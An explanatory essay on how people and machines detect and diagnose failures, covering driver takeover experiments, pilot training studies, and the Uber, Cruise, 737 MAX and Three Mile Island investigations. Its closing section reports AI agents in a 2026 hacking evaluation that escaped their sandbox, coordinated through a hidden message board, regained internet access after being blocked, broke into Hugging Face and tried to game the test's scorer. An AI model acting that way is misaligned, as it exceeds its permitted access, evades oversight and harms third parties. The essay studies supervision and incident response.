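UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* reports tests with 60 people in a simulator. After a highly distracting drive, it took 3 to 4 seconds for 90% of them to look at the road, 6 to 7 seconds to get their hands and feet on the controls, and 7 to 8 seconds to switch off the automation. They took several seconds more to look at the mirrors and speedometer, which a driver needs to do to change lanes safely.

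Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness. It includes perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured it in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* by showing 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged those cars' speeds relative to their own. Their layouts improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

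That delay matters because two situations can look alike at a glance. A car 40 metres behind in the next lane may be keeping pace or closing at 50 km/h, and pulling out is safe only if it is keeping pace.

But a driver does not need a perfect map of the traffic to avoid a crash. In a later experiment, Lu, Happee and de Winter showed 32 people clips of traffic, some of which had a stationary car ahead, and asked them to reconstruct the traffic and say what they would do. The correlations between how accurately people reconstructed the traffic and how well they chose were low to moderate. Like the monitor in the metacognitive loop, a driver only needs to know enough to choose between the available responses. For example, someone who can safely brake in a straight line needs to know less than someone who has to swerve.

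Other studies test whether drivers look for hazards that are not yet visible, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a van. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who had been in control throughout with drivers who resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before such a hazard. Drivers needed about 8 seconds to match those who had never given up control. In a similar comparison, drivers who had been playing a game on a tablet looked towards 29% of hidden hazards when they had 4 seconds' notice and 47% when they had 6.

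Takeover time may depend on a driver's spare capacity, the mental effort left for a new task, as well as on awareness. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separates the two. Drivers with better awareness looked back at the road and activated the control switch sooner, but after accounting for spare capacity, awareness added little to predictions of the full takeover time. A driver may see the problem promptly and still be too overloaded to work out a response.

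### Trained people and unfamiliar faults

Motorists get little training in takeovers, but airline pilots practise emergencies regularly. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Casner, Geven and Williams tested whether this practice helps when an emergency is unexpected. They gave 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator three emergencies from their regular training: an aerodynamic stall (a loss of lift), wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced every emergency both as it is usually presented in training and at an unexpected moment.

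In the familiar version, the pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way, but in the unexpected version their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly. Casner and colleagues suggest that routine tests give pilots practice in carrying out a response but not in recognising when they need it. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure does not have to diagnose it.

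The two versions differed in timing as well as surprise, and an emergency may be harder to handle at some points in a flight than at others. Even so, the results are strong evidence against using a rehearsed test to predict how an expert will handle a real fault. Training with more varied and less predictable faults seems to help pilots handle unexpected situations, though it cannot include every fault they might meet.

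Engineers who run large websites have more time than pilots, but may find faults harder to locate. Chat logs from one incident begin before dawn, when an automatic alert woke an engineer who worked on search. Searches, monitoring charts and the public website had all slowed down. The engineers first switched to another group of servers, which did not help. Some then blamed a system that stores frequently used data in memory, while others suspected the network.

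A network engineer with access to measurements the others lacked found unusually heavy traffic on the link between two data centres. About an hour into the incident, somebody remembered a change from earlier that week, which had sent backup copies across that link instead of keeping them within each data centre. The change had caused no trouble until the weekly backup started. The engineers had detected the problem at the start, but the symptoms appeared in several places far from the cause, and nobody had access to all the evidence.

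In another incident, a small share of requests disappeared before reaching the servers. The normal alarms did not go off, and one engineer noticed the errors only because of a custom email alert. The team removed some test machines, but the errors continued. Eventually, a network engineer found that a new routing rule had reactivated an old one, which was sending requests to a machine that no longer existed. Removing both rules stopped the errors, although the team still did not know why the rules had interacted.

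The engineers needed only part of a diagnosis to make that repair: they had to know which rules to remove. Removing them restored the service but did not prevent two other rules from interacting in the same way. These detailed accounts cover incidents chosen for what they reveal about diagnosis, so they can't be used to estimate how long a typical incident takes.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a general reason for such difficulties in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which is likely to happen in the cases the designers could not handle.

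Automation also deprives operators of what they need to take over. Manual skills deteriorate without use. Operators learn how the plant behaves by applying what they know and seeing the results, so an operator who only watches may never acquire that knowledge. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no such preparation.

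Monitoring an automated system is a poor substitute for controlling it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch well for rare events for more than about half an hour. The automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the system can no longer do so. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

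The experiments support her point about awareness. In a quarter of an hour, Gold and colleagues' drivers lost enough awareness to manoeuvre two to three times as violently as people who had kept driving. Decayed skills cannot explain the difference, because these drivers had driven the simulator manually earlier in the same session. The faster second takeovers in Zhang and colleagues' review suggest that practice matters too, although the drivers may simply have been expecting another request.

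The evidence on skills is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these mental tasks. Bainbridge's warning about manual skills therefore looks too strong for these pilots, but the results support her warning about understanding, because the skills that had faded were the ones a person needs for diagnosis.

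Automation can make a system safer overall even if her argument is correct. Suppose manual drivers have 100 crashes over a given distance, and automation prevents 95 of them but adds 5 through failed takeovers. The total would fall to 10, even though drivers handled the remaining emergencies badly. Takeover experiments don't measure how many emergencies automation prevents, because they test how people perform after it fails.

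### What UN rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems. It took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, which later amendments raised to as much as 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving while it waits. The warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum-risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on.

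This manoeuvre may not start until at least 10 seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. Its deceleration should normally not exceed 4 m/s². When the need for a takeover is foreseeable, such as at the end of a motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point. At a constant 130 km/h, the car would cover 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking, so the demand would have to start at least 524 metres before the exit, compared with about 200 metres at 60 km/h.

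For an unexpected event, the system must issue the takeover demand as soon as it detects the need. The driver may then have less than 10 seconds before a collision, so the regulation also requires an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, when a crash is imminent. Ten seconds is long compared with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but Lu and colleagues' participants were still getting better at judging speed after 10 seconds.

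The regulation also allows a system to treat drivers as attentive if their gaze or head is mainly directed at the road or mirrors. Cameras can check this, but not whether a driver has noticed a car approaching from behind, so a driver might pass the check and still change lanes into that car's path.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, covers assistance systems that require constant attention from the driver. These systems must monitor whether the driver is engaged and issue stronger warnings if not. A broader regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, relies more on a safety case, in which the manufacturer presents a structured argument and evidence that its system is safe. That could allow different time budgets in different vehicles. For example, the simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* allowed its driver to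 sleep and gave 30 seconds' notice before it stopped.

### People who supervise software agents

There is much less direct evidence about people who take over from software agents, but experts took about 27 minutes to label each failed run in Who&When. An agent that acts every two seconds would take about 810 more steps in that time. The experts were aiming for accurate labels, so a supervisor who only had to choose a response might be faster, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

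Unlike a car, a software agent can often stop immediately. If an agent is drafting a report, its supervisor can pause it and spend the afternoon reading the log. The time budget is then almost unlimited, so the 2.72-second average for drivers doesn't apply. But if the agent is deleting customer records or sending payments, a pause after the alarm may come too late, as the requests did in the lane-keeping tests. Stopping halfway through an operation can also do damage, for instance when an agent has removed an old database but not yet activated its replacement.

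Developers can require a person's approval before any action that is hard to undo. The agent then waits, so the person has time to check the action before it happens. But this also makes the person watch for rare problems, a job that Bainbridge thought people did badly. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 8 seconds to check properly. The supervisor would spend more than two hours checking harmless requests for every harmful one, and would be tempted to approve requests without reading them. Requiring approval for only a few serious actions would reduce that temptation, but only if the software can recognise which actions are serious.

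The pilot experiments suggest that developers could test supervisors by planting a fault at an unannounced point in ordinary work and recording separately when the supervisor notices it, stops the agent and correctly identifies the cause. Rehearsing a known failure would mostly test whether the supervisor knows how to stop the agent. The web incidents also show why the supervisor needs more than the agent's own log. The engineers could not find the overloaded link until somebody with the network measurements joined them, and an agent's supervisor may likewise need to see recent changes to the tools and data the agent uses.

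## Accident investigations: cars, aircraft and a nuclear reactor

Accident investigators study failures that nobody planned, whereas takeover experiments use hazards that researchers chose and that cannot hurt anyone. Investigators sometimes have logs that record events to a hundredth of a second. In the four cases below, machines or people noticed something quickly but misread it, or had trouble choosing a response.

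| Case | First sign | Interpretation | Response | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | An object near the road, 5.6 seconds before impact | A vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, changing repeatedly | Gentle slowing, 0.2 seconds before impact | A pedestrian crossing with a bicycle |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | A collision, at the moment of impact | A side impact | Pulling over | A pedestrian under the car |
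| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | A stall warning and conflicting instruments, at take-off | Unclear, with several alerts at once | Different for each crew | One sensor reading far too high |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | More than 100 alarms in the first few minutes | Too much water in the cooling system | Cutting the emergency water supply | A valve stuck open, letting water out |

### Uber: an object with a changing label

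On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the software's labels for the woman and its predictions of where she would go.

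| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
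| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her previous positions. It usually assumed that a newly labelled object was stationary. If a label lasted long enough for the software to record a short history, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after tracking them consistently as a pedestrian.

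The car detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but detected an error only at 1.2 seconds, when the software registered that its planned path would lead to a collision. Error detection came late because it depended on a diagnosis. The software predicted the woman's path from the label it had given her. A monitor that only compared her successive positions could have registered that something was moving towards the car's lane without identifying it. The constant relabelling was also a warning sign, and a monitor in Gilpin's later simulation of the crash flagged it.

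Uber then changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. But it also recognised her as a pedestrian and allowed for people crossing mid-block, so the simulation does not show how much the retained positions contributed.

When the old software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and wanted to give the software time to check the hazard or to give the operator time to take over. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely. By then it was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. It hit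 the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows what these rules cost. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22.4 metres from her. At the software's maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², it needed

19.3² / (2 × 7) = 26.6 metres

to stop, so it could not have avoided her within that limit. Braking at this rate immediately would still have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. Police tests showed that the car's brakes could manage 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop in about 21 metres if they had reached full force at once. The limits on braking therefore mattered as much as the one-second wait.

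Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but 6 seconds before impact she looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about 1 second before impact and started to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and concludes that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Two seconds would have been tight, since the average takeover time in experiments was 2.72 seconds.

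The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, a separate monitor that might have saved the woman, but Uber's installation disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

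The Board's statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to watch the road. The Board also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Its findings describe the changing labels as a limitation whose risks Uber should have anticipated and managed. A programmer repairing the software would look for the mechanism that discarded the woman's earlier positions, but the Board also looked for the sources of the risk, which included Uber's decision to rely on one poorly supervised person.

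### Cruise: a safe stop followed by a dangerous one

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

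Cruise (2024) gave a California regulator a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the report and the analysis.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software detects a collision and classifies it as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
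| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software registers a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The software correctly detected the collision but misjudged where the pedestrian was. Its tracking of her was inaccurate just before impact, partly because the car's body blocked the lidar's view. It therefore classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

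The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should have kept it still. But the software's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable stopping place. If the software had located the impact correctly, or if its map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found that the software applied the same rules after hitting anything other than a vehicle, so its trouble in recognising the woman as a pedestrian did not contribute to the pull-over. The response depended on where the software judged her to be.

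Stopping in place would not have required that diagnosis, because it was an acceptable response to all the likely situations.

| What may have happened | If the car stays still | If the car pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle scraped its side | It blocks a lane | It clears the lane |
| A person is lying in front | It does not run the person over | It may run the person over |
| A person is underneath | It does not drag the person | It drags the person |

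Pulling over is better only in the first row, so the software had to rule out the other two before moving. Suppose that running over or dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Pulling over then makes sense only if the chance that somebody is in the way is below about 1 in 100,000. The software had just hit something it had tracked poorly, so it had no basis for assuming the chance was that low. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that "an impact of some sort" had occurred and would have investigated before driving on. Detecting the collision would have been enough reason for that driver to stay still.

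This argument depends on the setting. A car that stops on a railway crossing may need to move even if it has just hit something. Blocking traffic on an ordinary street is also a problem, and Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by obstructing emergency crews and other road users. The industry calls the stable stop that a failing car aims for a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that such a stop does not necessarily carry the lowest possible risk. He argues that the car should at least have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff, who connected within about five seconds, by which time it was already moving.

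The software detected an error without diagnosing its cause. It stopped the car, which was dragging the woman, because the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them, but it never classified or tracked them after the impact.

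Cruise's staff also took hours to work out what had happened. Until early morning, the longest video most of them had was a 14-second clip that ended before the car pulled over. They focused on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement saying the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. A contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car, but the company as a whole did not learn of the dragging until an engineer's message at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28 a.m.

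### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and several alerts

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the aircraft stalls. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which responded to a high angle by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. A high reading from one sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

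On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. The NTSB's September 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* examines how Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had expected pilots to deal with such a failure.

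Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots in the test had far fewer signs to interpret than the accident crews did.

| What the pilots could notice | Simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Stabiliser wheel turning | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier controls | Yes | Yes |
| Nose dropping | Yes | Yes |
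| Control column shaking to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Airspeed readings that disagree | No | Yes |
| Altitude readings that disagree | No | Yes |

Boeing told the Board that it was testing the response to an unwanted MCAS movement "regardless of underlying cause". This seems sensible, because a pilot can stop the stabiliser without knowing why it is moving. But the cause also determined which other alerts the pilots would have to deal with at the same time. A shaking control column suggests a stall, while airspeed readings that disagree suggest a faulty instrument and have their own checklist. Amid these alerts, the pilots had to recognise that the moving stabiliser was the most urgent problem.

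Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, immediately act to reduce the forces on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions, and Boeing used them to justify classifying the hazard as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined the safety requirements for the design.

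Three crews responded differently to this kind of sensor error. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the crash. When the nose kept dropping, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. This was active diagnosis, because changing one input showed him which part of the system to keep off. The crew completed the flight by adjusting the stabiliser by hand, without needing to know that a sensor was wrong.

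The next crew did not use the switches. Over six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement, but not fully for the last few.

The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls to stay level. Flight data suggest that they turned the motor back on about 32 seconds before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

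The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots and require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure. These findings fit the experiment by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots responded well to rehearsed emergencies and less well to unexpected ones.

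The Board also recommended diagnostic tools that show pilots which actions matter most. It compared the two crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when blocked airspeed probes produced a succession of failure messages. French investigators found that the messages did not help the crew identify the problem quickly or connect it to the right procedure.

MCAS could have stayed off whenever the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, without determining which one was wrong. Boeing's later software works this way. The fallback does not require a diagnosis because flying without MCAS is less dangerous than letting it act on a false reading.

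### Three Mile Island: a valve that looked closed

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape.

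| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The relief valve opens |
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but does not |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps automatically start adding water |
| 4 to 5 minutes | The operators sharply reduce the flow of emergency water |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds that closed valves are blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators |
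| 2 hours 22 minutes | The operators close a second valve behind the stuck one, which stops the leak |

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The operators knew almost immediately that something was wrong. But they mistakenly thought the relief valve had closed, because a light on the control panel had gone out. That light showed only whether the control system was sending the electrical signal that held the valve open.

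Another instrument supported the wrong diagnosis. The reactor was losing water, but steam forming elsewhere in the cooling system was pushing some of what remained into the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. The rising level in the tank suggested that there was too much water. The operators' training had stressed that they must not let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would lose control of the pressure, so they reduced the emergency flow of water that the core needed.

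Other clues pointed to the stuck valve. The pipe behind it was hot, but the valve had already been leaking before the accident, so the heat did not seem unusual. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main panel. The operators also had to deal with another fault, the closed valves in the backup supply, which added to the confusion. One operator later testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the second valve.

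By then, the core had been partly uncovered, and nearly half of it eventually melted, although little radiation escaped the plant. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. As with the Cruise taxi, the machine had already reached a safer state without a diagnosis, and a mistaken diagnosis then undid it.

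### Procedures that start from symptoms

At the time, a reactor's emergency procedures generally required operators to decide which kind of accident they were facing, such as a small leak or a broken steam pipe, and then follow the instructions for it. If they chose the wrong accident, they could follow its instructions perfectly and still make matters worse. Two simultaneous faults might not match any of the prepared cases.

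After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to revise these procedures, and the industry developed versions based on symptoms. Operators check a few conditions that matter in any accident, including whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether enough water is cooling the core, whether heat can leave the system and whether the containment building is intact. If a measurement is outside its safe range, they follow steps to restore that condition, whatever caused the problem.

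One such measurement is the subcooling margin:

subcooling margin = boiling point at the current pressure − coolant temperature

A reactor like Three Mile Island's normally runs at about 15 megapascals, a pressure at which water boils at about 342 °C. Coolant at 300 °C therefore has a margin of 42 degrees before it boils. If a leak reduces the pressure to 8 megapascals, the boiling point falls to about 295 °C, and the same water can start to boil. In plants of this design, operators are supposed to run the emergency pumps at full flow when the margin is lost, whether the cause is a stuck valve or a cracked pipe.

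At Three Mile Island, the coolant reached its boiling point about six minutes into the accident. A rule based on the margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point would have required the operators to restore the emergency flow more than two hours before they stopped the leak. To apply it, they would have needed only a pressure reading, a temperature reading and a table of boiling points.

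The drawback of this approach is that the response is not fitted to the fault. Full emergency flow can keep the core covered, but it does not close the stuck valve, so water keeps escaping. It may also be more than a minor fault requires, and pumping cold water into a hot, pressurised reactor vessel stresses the steel. Some accidents still need a diagnosis. If a tube breaks inside a steam generator, radioactive water can escape outside the containment building, so operators have to identify the damaged generator and isolate it.

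Many plants therefore combine the two approaches. Operators follow diagnostic steps for familiar accidents while someone separately checks the general safety conditions. If a critical condition fails, restoring it takes priority over the diagnosis. This limits the harm from a wrong diagnosis, and operators can still benefit when the diagnosis is correct.

A symptom-based rule also has to use the right symptom. The operators at Three Mile Island were already following such a rule when they tried to stop the pressuriser from filling, but it misled them because the level could rise while the reactor was losing water. On the 737 MAX, the procedure for a runaway stabiliser worked whatever was causing the movement, but the crews had to choose it while facing other symptoms that matched other checklists. Reactor procedures handle competing symptoms by ranking the safety conditions, so operators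 know which one to restore first.

### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports cannot show how often detection without diagnosis leads to an accident, because investigators seldom study alarms that people handled well. Suppose operators respond to 1,000 alarms and initially misdiagnose 300 of them, and ten of those mistakes lead to accidents. Every accident report would describe a misdiagnosis, even though 290 of the 300 misdiagnoses caused no accident. The reports would also omit the 700 alarms that the operators diagnosed correctly.

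The first Lion Air crew's success was documented largely because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. Three Mile Island had a similar precursor in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor by the same manufacturer. The operators there also reduced the emergency water because the pressuriser was filling, but they found the leak after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at low power, and its core was undamaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but Three Mile Island did not receive them before the accident.

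The Uber case has the same gap. The company's test cars had travelled the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. The NTSB reconstructs one of those journeys in detail, but that doesn't show how often the software had changed its label for a pedestrian without causing harm. Without that number, nobody can say how strong a warning the changing labels would have been.

Who commissions an investigation can also limit it. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. According to Carrier Management (2024), GM commissioned the Exponent analysis. Its public version is heavily redacted. Quinn Emanuel also did not interview the regulators who accused Cruise of withholding information. These limits matter more for the dispute about what Cruise told regulators than for the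 dragging itself, which the car's data and video recorded.

Hindsight makes some clues look more obvious than they were. About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise taxi hit the pedestrian, the software's predicted paths for her and for the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her either. Koopman applies a different standard, arguing that the taxi had enough information to recognise a dangerous situation and could have avoided the impact by braking promptly when she fell into its lane. Some Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the taxi to track a pedestrian through such an event.

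To settle that disagreement, researchers would need to know how often the software predicts crossing paths in the next lane when no collision follows, which they can't learn from reconstructing a single crash. If such predictions are rare, the software missed a useful warning, but if they occur at every busy junction, braking each time would cause many false alarms and perhaps rear-end crashes.

The same caution applies when engineers test a repair on the accident that prompted it. Uber's revised software avoided the pedestrian in simulation, but the engineers already knew which mistakes to correct. Uber also reported that removing the one-second wait had not increased false alarms. It was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this result may not hold at 45 mph, the speed its cars had travelled in Tempe.

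## Incident reports on AI agents: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The people in those accidents had between a few seconds and a few hours to work out what was wrong, whereas OpenAI took 23 days. On 27 June 2026, a security tool raised an alert about AI agents that the company was testing. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found evidence that these agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

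The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep agents off the internet. It also turned off some safeguards so that the scores would show a model's full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

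### What OpenAI noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity | An ExploitGym run had caused it | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | Signs of a serious compromise, after an outage | The compromise gave full control of an internal server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
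| 7 July | – | – | Resumed the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Nothing at OpenAI, while its agents broke into Hugging Face | – | – |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an intrusion | Neither company connected it with OpenAI's agents | OpenAI asked whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on the internal server | ExploitGym was the source again | Began stopping the runs |
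| 20 July | Matching evidence at both companies | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

The responders on 27 June traced the alert to the right source and found that agents were using an internal server as a message board. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Finding the source may have made the alert seem less urgent, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. Identifying the program that set off the alarm did not show whether it was still doing only what the staff had asked.

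On 5 July staff had much stronger evidence and responded much more forcefully. They revoked the agents' access, restricted what the agents could request from the server, and reported the weakness to the company that makes the server software. These measures closed the routes the responders had found, but the agents could still look for others. According to OpenAI's log, agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and started a new message board that afternoon.

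According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed, or recognise how significant the communication between agents was. But the responders of 27 June had found the board, and another internal team had seen agents using one around 26 May. Some people in the company therefore knew parts of the diagnosis before the evaluations resumed, but that knowledge had not reached the leaders. Cruise had a similar problem on the night of its crash.

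OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but adds that this is clearer in hindsight. Its report does not give the number of similar alerts in the same months that were false alarms, so outsiders cannot judge how unusual the June alert looked at the time.

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems. The responders acted before they knew of any connection with Hugging Face. They could also have stopped the run on 27 June without a full diagnosis, although they had less reason for alarm then.

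### Whose agents they were

Diagnosing the intrusion required answering three separate questions: whose agents had broken in, what they were trying to do, and what in their training had produced the behaviour. Identifying whose agents they were took about a day from the alert of 19 July.

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main revelations of OpenAI's report. Hugging Face had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, and the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

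The answer came from comparing the two companies' evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. It also reported that it had found the name of OpenAI's server and the same account on that service during its investigation.

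The new evidence helped because it connected facts that each company had been interpreting separately, as with the second thermometer on the heated tank. More of OpenAI's own alerts might only have confirmed that an evaluation was misbehaving, not that it had harmed Hugging Face. The companies had been in contact since 17 July, but OpenAI had approached Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI does not state when Hugging Face first found the server's name, so it is unclear whether a fuller exchange that day would have identified the agents sooner.

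### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In its account, the agents looked for solutions online instead of solving the tasks themselves. Outside investigators found that agents more often joined the attack to try to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked than to look for solutions.

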